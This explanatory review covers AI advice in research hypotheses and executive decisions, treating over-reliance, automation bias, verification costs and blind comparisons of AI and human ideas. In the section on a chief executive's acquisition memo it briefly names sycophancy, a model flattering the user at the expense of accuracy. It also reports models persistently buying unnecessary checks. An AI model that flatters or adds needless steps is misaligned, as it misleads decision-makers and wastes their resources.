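# AI assistance in forming hypotheses and making leadership decisions: benefits and the risk of over-reliance

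## Two uses of AI advice and the terms needed to judge them

AI advice is any suggestion, forecast, ranking or recommendation from an AI system that a person may accept or reject. Most of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and write answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers use these models to look for ideas worth testing, and leaders of companies, ministries and universities use them to think through decisions. The advice can save months of reading or supply an option that nobody involved had considered. It can also be wrong but read as fluently as correct advice, and people may follow it.

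A biologist who asks which approved drugs might also treat Alzheimer's disease is doing hypothesis generation, which means proposing testable answers to a research question before anyone runs the test. A chief executive who asks whether to buy a competitor faces a leadership decision, which is a choice made by someone who directs an organisation or state. Such decisions are usually rare and hard to reverse, and it usually takes a long time to learn whether they were right. The biologist can test ten drugs from a list and discard seven, but the chief executive can choose only one option and will never see how the other would have turned out.

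### What a model does with each request

In May 2023, Yan, Grabowska and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, almost exactly the biologist's question (*Leveraging generative AI to prioritize drug repurposing candidates for Alzheimer's disease*, 2024). They asked for the twenty most promising drugs in each of ten separate conversations and got 59 different names in total. For the ten drugs named most often, they used two large collections of health records to compare people who had taken the drug by the age of 65 with similar people who never had. Metformin, a diabetes drug, was associated with a 33% lower risk of Alzheimer's, simvastatin with a 16% lower risk and losartan with a 24% lower risk, although the two collections showed opposite associations for losartan. These results don't establish that the drugs reduced the risk, because matching can't remove every difference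 between people who take a drug and people who don't.

The favourites were also drugs that papers already mention often in connection with Alzheimer's, as Yan and colleagues point out. A list of them is still of some use to a biologist facing the roughly 233,000 papers that a PubMed search on the subject returns, but it is closer to a summary of opinion in the field than to a discovery. A more recent study, *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, checked an LLM's ranking of 90 compounds against patient records. The model picked out memantine, which doctors already prescribe for Alzheimer's, as well as magnesium and the chemotherapy drug carmustine, which the records did not support. The researchers count those last two in the model's favour, as possibilities the patient data would have missed, but they could just as easily be false leads.

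A model's ranking of ideas is useful only if it is more accurate than one people could easily make without it. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used six freely downloadable models as LLM judges, which score ideas in place of human experts. The models had to predict which drug targets (the proteins that drugs act on) would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a target that did enter a trial above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On trials that began after their training data ended, the models scored between 0.72 and 0.77, while a simple count of each target's past trials in the same area of medicine scored 0.75. Scores rose as high as 0.94 when the researchers gave the models an up-to-date database, but mostly because the database contained the trial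 they were supposed to predict.

Siu and colleagues tested no frontier models and asked for a single yes or no without written reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. The models were also predicting entry into a trial, which shows what companies chose to test rather than which drugs work. A model can do well at this by reproducing the habits of the field.

Some of what the biologist needs is in no document. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list two such gaps. One is tacit laboratory knowledge, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which published recipes need an adjustment that nobody wrote down. The other is the results of failed experiments. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a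 set of social-science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. The share in biology may differ, but null results are probably underreported there too. In one case Bisht and colleagues describe, researchers recovered unpublished failed syntheses and included them in the training data for a machine learning model, which then beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of crystals.

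The gap matters most to a biologist who wants to predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular drug will do nothing for Alzheimer's patients. This prediction is a substantive null hypothesis, unlike the textbook null hypothesis, which researchers set up mainly to reject. The papers that would support it are the ones most likely to be missing. Letting the model search the literature does not help much, since a search can find only what somebody has written. A person also has to decide first that Alzheimer's is the problem to work on, and whether a cheap drug with a small effect would be worth more than an expensive one with a large effect.

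The model will write the chief executive a competent memo that covers the reasons for and against the purchase, ways to value the target and the common problems of merging two firms. It will also make a recommendation if asked, but it is less clear how much that recommendation depends on the particular company. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to several models. Whatever the company's circumstances, the answers tended to favour differentiation over competing as a commodity, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short. These may often be good choices, but advice that stays the same when a company's circumstances change carries little information about those circumstances. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers comparing an LLM to "a freshly minted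 MBA or junior consultant".

A junior consultant can at least observe the company in person. The model lacks information about the rivalry between two division heads that would sink the merger, or the target's unpublished accounts, unless somebody types it in. It also lacks information about the executive's real aims, which may include being remembered for a large deal. If the wording of the question reveals the answer the executive wants, there is also a risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

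### Errors in relying on advice

The terms for these problems predate language models and come from research on people who work with autopilots, alarms and other automatic equipment. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and many will start to ignore the alarm.

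Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. A chief executive shows this bias by preferring a model's valuation of the competitor to the finance department's when the model's figure has more decimal places but the finance department's is based on better data.

The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the biologist spends a year on a drug from the list although a toxicity report in the same folder rules it out. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made one in 1995, when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground. An executive makes the same error by assuming a model's list of risks is complete and never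 asking about a pending lawsuit that it leaves out. Omission errors are probably harder to catch in leadership, because the memo may contain no incorrect statement for anyone to challenge.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means paying less attention to a machine that seems to be working. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most executives' working days are much like this, although the research long predates chatbots.

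Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when following it would have done better, as when a biologist rejects a good candidate only because a chatbot proposed it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as when the biologist keeps metformin and drops the toxic compound. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this as an ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. A fixed policy of trust or distrust therefore does not qualify, even when it happens to give the right result.

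To measure any of this, an experimenter needs the person's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such a scheme, and adding under-reliance to it gives four outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
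| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |

The table has no row for cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the advice. This omission matters because, if both are wrong in the same way, the advice may reinforce a mistake that the person would otherwise have later questioned, and the experiment will not measure this effect.

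*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews simpler measures that researchers also use. Advice acceptance is how often the final answer matches the advice. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the advice. For numerical judgements, the weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves. For example, an executive who values the competitor at $400 million, reads a model's figure of $500 million and settles on $450 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. None of these measures shows whether people should have changed their answers.

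The value of AI advice depends heavily on whether the person using it can tell when to doubt it. Calibration is the match between how confident a person or model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers 70% confidence, about seventy are correct, and a reader can use the model's confidence levels to decide which answers to check. Calibration is difficult to establish for leadership decisions outside the laboratory, because few executives write down their own view of an acquisition before they consult anyone, and whether the deal succeeded may be unclear for five years and still disputed after that.

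### Three comparisons

Whether AI advice "works" depends on what a researcher compares it with. The researcher can compare a person using AI with the same person, or a similar one, working without it, with the AI alone, or with a person who takes advice from colleagues.

Suppose a manager working alone picks the better of two investments 60% of the time, and a model alone does so 80% of the time. The manager reaches 72% with the model's advice and 74% with a colleague's. Accuracy with advice depends on how often the manager accepts right advice and how often wrong advice. A vendor can truthfully advertise a gain of 12 points, but a critic can point out that leaving the choice to the model would have scored 8 points higher, and asking a colleague 2 points higher. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, which here would require a score above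 80%.

Research shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare experiments that measured different things. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The same researchers' earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older, non-generative systems and found a similar gain of 0.64 and shortfall of 0.23.

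The shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Individual results vary very widely around both averages, so neither average predicts the result in a given laboratory or boardroom. People gained most from AI where the AI alone was stronger than they were, which is reassuring about the gain but casts doubt on whether human judgement adds anything to what the AI achieves alone.

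Experiments less often compare AI advice with advice from colleagues, but this is the comparison a chief executive most needs. Hardly any chief executives decide without advice, so the realistic alternative to the model is the finance director or a fellow board member. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) made a similar comparison with a final sample of 572 people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. Because human advice had no effect either, the result looks more like evidence that it is hard to talk people into a different donation than like a weakness of AI. The advisers were not experts and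 a donation has no correct size, so the experiment tested whether people liked the advice and were influenced by it, not whether the advice was good.

### AI systems in late 2026

These experiments span several generations of technology, so the older results need dates. When Yan and colleagues questioned GPT-4 in 2023, it sometimes returned a list that read "Drug A, Drug B", and they had to restart the conversation. By October 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were doing most of the work of the *AutoAnalysis* review. Running on OpenAI's GPT-6 models, they screened 15,495 records, examined the 2,403 that passed and extracted the statistics. A model from a rival company, Anthropic, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even Bisht and colleagues, who doubt that current systems can do natural science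 on their own, do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. Use has also grown. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. In the same week, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced the wider release of assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and offer help before the user asks. Because the technology has changed, results from 2023 or 2024 are poor evidence of how good a current model's advice is. They may be better evidence of how people treat advice, since the pooled figures changed little between the two reviews.

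Evidence on the quality of AI advice and how people use it comes from theory, blind comparisons of ideas, laboratory tests of hypotheses and randomised experiments. Publication records, surveys of leaders and reported cases cover everyday use, where advice is not randomly assigned, so cause and effect are harder to establish.

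## What theory predicts about when AI advice helps

A short formula gives the accuracy of a person who takes advice. Suppose a manager answers many questions that each have one right answer, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. Let

- p be the share of questions the AI gets right,
- h1 be the manager's unaided accuracy on those questions,
- h2 be the manager's unaided accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong,
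- a be the chance that the manager adopts correct advice after a wrong first answer,
- b be the chance that the manager gives up a right first answer for wrong advice.

The share of questions the manager finally gets right is then

p[h1 + (1 − h1)a] + (1 − p)h2(1 − b)

The formula's first part covers the questions the AI gets right, where the manager either already had the right answer or switches to it. The second part covers the questions the AI gets wrong, where the manager has to start with the right answer and keep it. The formula assumes that people keep a right answer when the AI confirms it, and that wrong advice never leads anyone from a wrong answer to the right one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version in which the person is equally accurate on both sets of questions. Separate accuracy values are more realistic, because people often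 get wrong the same questions that a model does.

The table shows the manager's score when h1 = 0.75, h2 = 0.5 and a = 0.8. It compares a good AI with a poor one, and a manager who often falls for wrong advice with one who rarely does.

| AI alone (p) | Right answers given up for wrong advice (b) | Manager alone | Manager with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
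| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.675 |

With the good AI and b = 0.6, the manager gains ten points but does no better than the AI alone. Only the more resistant manager, with b = 0.2, achieves complementarity. With the poor AI, the manager who often gives way does worse than with no advice.

The manager rejects correct advice on 4% of all questions (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2). On another 10%, the manager starts with the right answer and the AI is wrong. To beat the AI, the manager must keep more than 40% of those right answers, which puts the break-even point at b = 0.6.

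A manager who can't tell good advice from bad will adopt both equally often, so a = b. The formula then gives a score between the manager's own accuracy and the AI's. For example, someone who decides by coin toss whether to follow the good AI scores 0.75, halfway between 0.70 and 0.80. Trusting the AI more moves the score closer to the AI's accuracy, but the score can exceed both accuracies only if a exceeds b by enough.

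Berger and colleagues measured both trust and discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. In one of their datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so following the AI more often would have helped. In another, people classified book reviews with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%, so more trust would not have helped much, but a large improvement in discrimination would have. Across ten datasets from 2019 to 2024, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and gave up right answers for wrong advice in about 20%. That is enough discrimination to gain from the AI but too little to outperform it.

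Many features that make advice more convincing raise both a and b. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing them did not change participants' decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases.

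Better models also make complementarity harder to reach. If p rises to 0.95 and the manager's habits stay the same, the manager scores at most 0.93 even with b = 0, because the AI makes few errors to correct and gives plenty of good advice to reject. On questions like these, the manager would do better to accept every answer, but deciding to do so requires knowing that p is 0.95. On many questions that leaders face, nobody knows p.

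### Searching for ideas and screening them

A biologist looking for a drug first searches for ideas and then screens them. Screening here means any cheap judgement about which ideas deserve an expensive test. A colleague, a computer simulation or an LLM judge can do it. If a share r of the ideas is true, and screening passes a share t of the true ideas and a share f of the false ones, the share of true ideas among those that pass is

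rt / [rt + (1 − r)f]

Suppose the biologist has 1,000 ideas and 1% are true. Screening that passes 80% of true ideas and 10% of false ones will let through 8 true ideas and 99 false ones. About 7.5% of the ideas that reach the laboratory are then true, so the biologist needs about 13 tests per success, compared with 100 without screening. But screening also rejects two true ideas, and probably nobody will find out that they were true.

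The biologist gains most by rejecting more false ideas, because they are far more common than true ones. Halving the share of false ideas that pass, from 10% to 5%, cuts the number of tests per success to about 7. Passing every true idea instead of 80% cuts it only to about 11.

The 1% is high for some kinds of research. *Computational design of substrate selective inhibition* reports that laboratories can expect about one active molecule per thousand when they test large collections automatically. At that rate, the same screening would leave about 126 tests per success. The study's own computer screening did much better. It cut roughly 12,000 molecules down to a short list, and 2 of the 20 candidates sent for evaluation worked, although the starting share of usable molecules may have differed.

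If a model gives the biologist ten times as many ideas of the same quality, 1,070 pass screening, of which 80 are true. A laboratory with money for 107 tests will still find about eight true ideas, but someone will have to read 10,000 proposals instead of 1,000. If the extra ideas are worse, so that only 0.5% of all the proposals are true, the number of tests per success doubles to about 26 and the laboratory finds fewer true ideas than before.

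A larger set of ideas does help if screening can rank ideas as well as pass or reject them, because the biologist can then use a stricter cut-off. With a cut-off that passes 30% of true ideas and 0.8% of false ones, 10,000 ideas yield 30 true and 79 false candidates, and the laboratory finds nearly four times as many successes with about the same number of tests. This benefit depends on whether the highest-ranked ideas are the best ones. An assistant that writes plausible proposals but can't rank them gives the biologist more to read and leaves them the harder task of choosing which ideas to test.

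Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of productivity in four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates, and testing. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them holds down the total, however high the others are. Taken literally, the formula also implies that doubling productivity in generating ideas doubles output. But they assume a team with enough scientists to run every necessary test. A laboratory with a fixed budget doesn't meet this assumption, so its extra ideas will have to wait to be tested.

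They see signs of such queues already. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in minutes what used to take years, and research they cite found that specialist laboratories responded by hiring more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions. In materials science, they expect that making compounds will limit the pace even where AI designs them quickly. Peer review, another kind of screening, relies on volunteers whose number does not grow with the number of manuscripts. Editors have long used poor writing as a reason for quick rejection, and language models make this harder by improving the prose of weak papers.

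Drug companies had a similar experience before language models existed. In the 1990s and 2000s they automated the testing of molecules, reasonably expecting that testing more would turn up more drugs. *Badapple*, a study of molecules that give misleading results in such tests, refers to the "documented failure of high-throughput alone to improve productivity". Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical progress. Many things changed over those sixty years, so this doesn't prove that easily generated candidates are useless, but it is a reason not to measure progress by the number of candidates.

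### Feedback on leadership decisions

The biologist also learns how much to trust the model by testing its hypotheses. After a hundred tests, the biologist knows roughly how often the model's top-ranked hypotheses fail. A chief executive who bought a competitor on a model's advice gets only one result, several years later, and luck will have played a large part in it.

Suppose that a wise acquisition succeeds 60% of the time and an unwise one 40%, because so much depends on interest rates, rivals and key staff. An executive who thought the advice to buy was equally likely to be right or wrong, and who sees the deal succeed five years later, should raise the probability that the advice was right only from 50% to 60%, so the outcome provides very little information about the adviser.

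Even when feedback is clear, it takes many cases to establish that a model is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule: after k checks without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). After ten successes, that bound is 26%. An executive who has followed a model through ten good decisions, which may be most of the large ones in a career, could still have an adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time. The rule also assumes that later decisions resemble the first ten.

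In terms of the first formula, an executive rarely knows p and has little chance to learn a better a or b from experience. The model's developers have a related problem, because they can measure progress most easily on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming exercises with automatic tests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But when they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

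That was a first result, and it covered research rather than management. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. If the gap extends to leadership, though, a model's record in mathematics or programming will make its business advice look better than it is. An executive who has watched a model fix software all year has good evidence about p for software, and may unknowingly assume the same p for mergers.

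Most real decisions involve both kinds of task. A recommendation to buy a competitor rests partly on claims that can be checked in an afternoon, such as the target's debts, the expiry dates of its patents and the arithmetic of the valuation. It also rests on questions that have no answer yet, such as whether the target's engineers will stay. An executive can treat the checkable claims much as the biologist treats a list of compounds. Checking them can expose a bad purchase, but it is not enough to establish that the purchase is wise.

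### When checking is worth the cost

Checking takes time, and sometimes the time costs more than the errors it would catch. Lijo works out the balance for a worker who receives a draft from an AI. Finding a serious error, if there is one, takes κ minutes on average, and repairing it takes R minutes. An error that slips through costs c minutes to deal with later. If the chance of not yet having found an error falls exponentially as the worker keeps looking, checking pays only when the probability q that the draft contains an error is above

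κ / (c − R)

If it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to clean up after a missed one, the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker whose model errs less often than that should stop checking. To show that the error rate is that low, the worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, by the same rule that gave 26% for the executive.

Above the threshold, the worker should check for κ × ln(q / threshold) minutes. This comes to about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and less than one minute when 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an undetected error, because the worker checks less when the model is better. Within this range, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate. Making errors easier to find, for example by having the model link every figure to its source, reduces the number that get through.

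Trusting the model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. When 10% of drafts contain an error, a worker who believes that only 1% do saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested what happens when the error rate is underestimated, using an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs for wrong figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The test doesn't show how people would respond.

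By the same calculation, checking a leadership decision can require a higher chance of error to be worthwhile than checking a routine draft. A bad acquisition does far more damage than a wrong figure in a memo, which argues for more checking, but a flaw in the reasoning behind it also takes far longer to find. Suppose the mistake would create 10,000 hours of work later and finding the flaw takes 500. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above about 5%, compared with 0.85% for the routine draft, although the mistake would create a thousand times as much work. If no amount of study before the deal would expose the flaw, as when it depends on what a rival does next year, further checking is wasted effort. The executive can then only make the decision smaller, slower or easier to reverse.

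A check is also worthless if no result would change what the person does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator's work before relying on it. In 32 of 74 scenarios, the best choice was to skip the test. In 17, neither available test could have reduced later costs, even if free, because the decision would have been the same whatever the result. Six models persistently bought unnecessary tests. A board that orders a second valuation after it has decided to make a purchase is doing much the same, although it may want the document for other reasons.

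*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that people also have to spend time reconciling contradictory advice with their own view, so advice they usually reject is less worth having. An experienced executive who overrules a model nine times out of ten may do better without its advice, unless the advice is very valuable in the tenth case.

These calculations assume that whoever decides how much to check also bears the consequences of the errors, which is often untrue in an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the worker's effort.

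Suppose a worker is poor at spotting AI errors, so checking isn't worthwhile, and doing the task takes 2 units of effort. Handing it to the AI lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units from this but saves 2, and so delegates. The institution loses 2.6 units and saves only 0.6. The worker has shown no automation bias and may know exactly how often the AI is wrong, so delegating is a sensible choice for the worker even though it looks like over-reliance to the institution.

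A better AI can make this worse. Suppose another worker, who would succeed 75% of the time against the AI's 65%, needs only 1 unit of effort for the same task. This worker would do it personally, because delegating would save 1 unit but lose 1.4. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 units, so this worker also delegates, and the chance of success falls from 75% to 70%. The problem disappears once the AI is as good as the worker, as it now is on many tasks. It could last longer in leadership, where it is hard to tell whether the AI or the leader is better, and where an executive who will leave before the results arrive has less reason to check than shareholders would want.

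### Advisers that make the same mistakes

A company that doubts one model may ask a second and a third. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the company becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The participants who judged used-car prices also became more confident when they saw agreement that carried no information.

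In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how independent three models were by having them forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, date from around 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro calls them a single oracle with noise and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. For equally accurate forecasters, averaging three with a correlation of 0.77 removes about 15% of the variance of their errors, while averaging three with a correlation of 0.2 removes over half.

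The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two people who answer "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never influenced each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them, so whether they agree "too much" depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. Still, all three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and combining their forecasts can't remove an error they all make in the same direction.

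For the biologist, whether a second round of screening is worth having depends on how independent the two judges' errors are. If a second judge with the same pass rates makes independent errors, 64% of true ideas and 1% of false ones survive both rounds, and the number of tests per success falls from 13 to about 2.5. If the second judge makes the same errors as the first, the number stays at 13. An LLM that screens its own ideas may well be close to this second case, because whatever led it to generate a false idea could also lead it to score that idea highly.

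Shared errors do more damage across a whole field or industry than in a single firm. Suppose screening misses a good compound 20% of the time. If ten companies screen independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives each the same answer, the chance is still 20%, even if every company chose the most accurate tool available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the general result, published in 2021, that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than several noisier, independent ones. Agrawal and colleagues also cite publication records that already suggest some narrowing in the topics studied by scientists who use AI.

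There is less sign that models have made human forecasters more alike. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's predictions moved towards the models' later predictions, but no more than would be expected from the crowd's general movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to copy them. Executives with no forecasting record might behave differently.

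Human and AI errors can also coincide without any copying, because models learn from what people have written. On the questions resolved before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases across five subject areas resembled those of the models, although five areas are too few to establish much. In the first formula, such shared biases lower h2, the person's accuracy where the AI is wrong. If h2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example with the good AI, a manager who never abandons a right answer for wrong advice still scores only 0.78, below the AI's 0.80. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it draws on different information, such as a visit to the factory or a finance director's knowledge of the unpublished accounts.

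## Blind comparisons of AI and human research ideas

A research idea takes months to test, but an expert can rate it in half an hour. Raters who know that a model wrote an idea may score it lower or higher for that reason, so researchers mix AI and human ideas and hide their sources. These blind ratings allow a fair comparison of how good the ideas look before anyone has tested them.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison of AI and human research ideas. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, $300 each to write one idea within ten days. Every idea had to be about prompting, meaning better ways to word requests to a language model. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, supplied an idea on the same topic as each human one.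 The agent read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

All the ideas followed one template, and an LLM rewrote them in one style. Si checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10. They also rated a third set of 49 ideas, which Si had picked by hand from the agent's output.

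The reviewers rated AI ideas higher for novelty than human ideas, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84. This difference held whether the researchers treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but chance could easily explain that gap. Overall scores were also close, at 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ones. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand had a higher overall average of 5.34, so the agent had not selected its best ideas.

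### What a high novelty score is worth

The agent and the researchers did not make the same effort. The agent chose from thousands of attempts, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) therefore treats the result as a comparison of two ways of producing ideas. The comparison is still realistic, since anyone who uses such an agent benefits from all those attempts. More attempts would not have helped much, because only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct.

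Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and the other half agreed with them 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement is 72% for papers submitted to a leading AI conference, whose reviewers can see results. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed 98 of the ideas and found that the correlation between two halves of the reviewers was only 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. An average over 49 ideas can be dependable even when single ratings are not, so the finding about novelty stands, but a researcher learns little from asking one colleague about one idea.

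An idea can also look new because the reviewer doesn't know the paper it resembles. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents had copied earlier work, and to look for the source. Most of the documents were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of the same agent. In 24% of cases, the experts found earlier papers that contained the whole method or a large part of it, and those papers' authors confirmed the match. These cases included two of the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published. The agent's own check for copying discards only about 1% of proposals.

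All 50 documents came from AI systems, so nobody knows how many human proposals would fail the same search. Reviewers in the blind comparison did consider earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. Still, half an hour is a short time to search the literature, and a model trained on most of it can easily reproduce a method the reviewer has never seen.

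### Scores after researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, with no indication of who had written it. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. The results were scored by 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas.

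| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' advantage. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, chance could explain that lead.

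Part of the fall is probably due to chance in which ideas were drawn. Before anyone carried them out, the 24 AI ideas had an average overall score of 5.38, compared with 4.83 for all 49 AI ideas. When reviewers agree so little, a high score is partly luck, and a second group of reviewers is unlikely to repeat it. Even measured from the average of all 49 ideas in each group, overall scores fell about twice as much for AI ideas (about 1.4 points) as for human ones (0.7).

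One AI proposal scored much lower after it was carried out. It promised to improve a model's cultural awareness and to have native speakers of many languages judge the results, which one reviewer called a possible "major contribution". The researcher could not afford the native speakers and used an LLM judge instead, which a later reviewer named as a weakness. Researchers made the same substitution for five other AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out all six does not change the conclusions. A more general reason for lower scores is that reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed it would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see that it hardly improved on a simple method.

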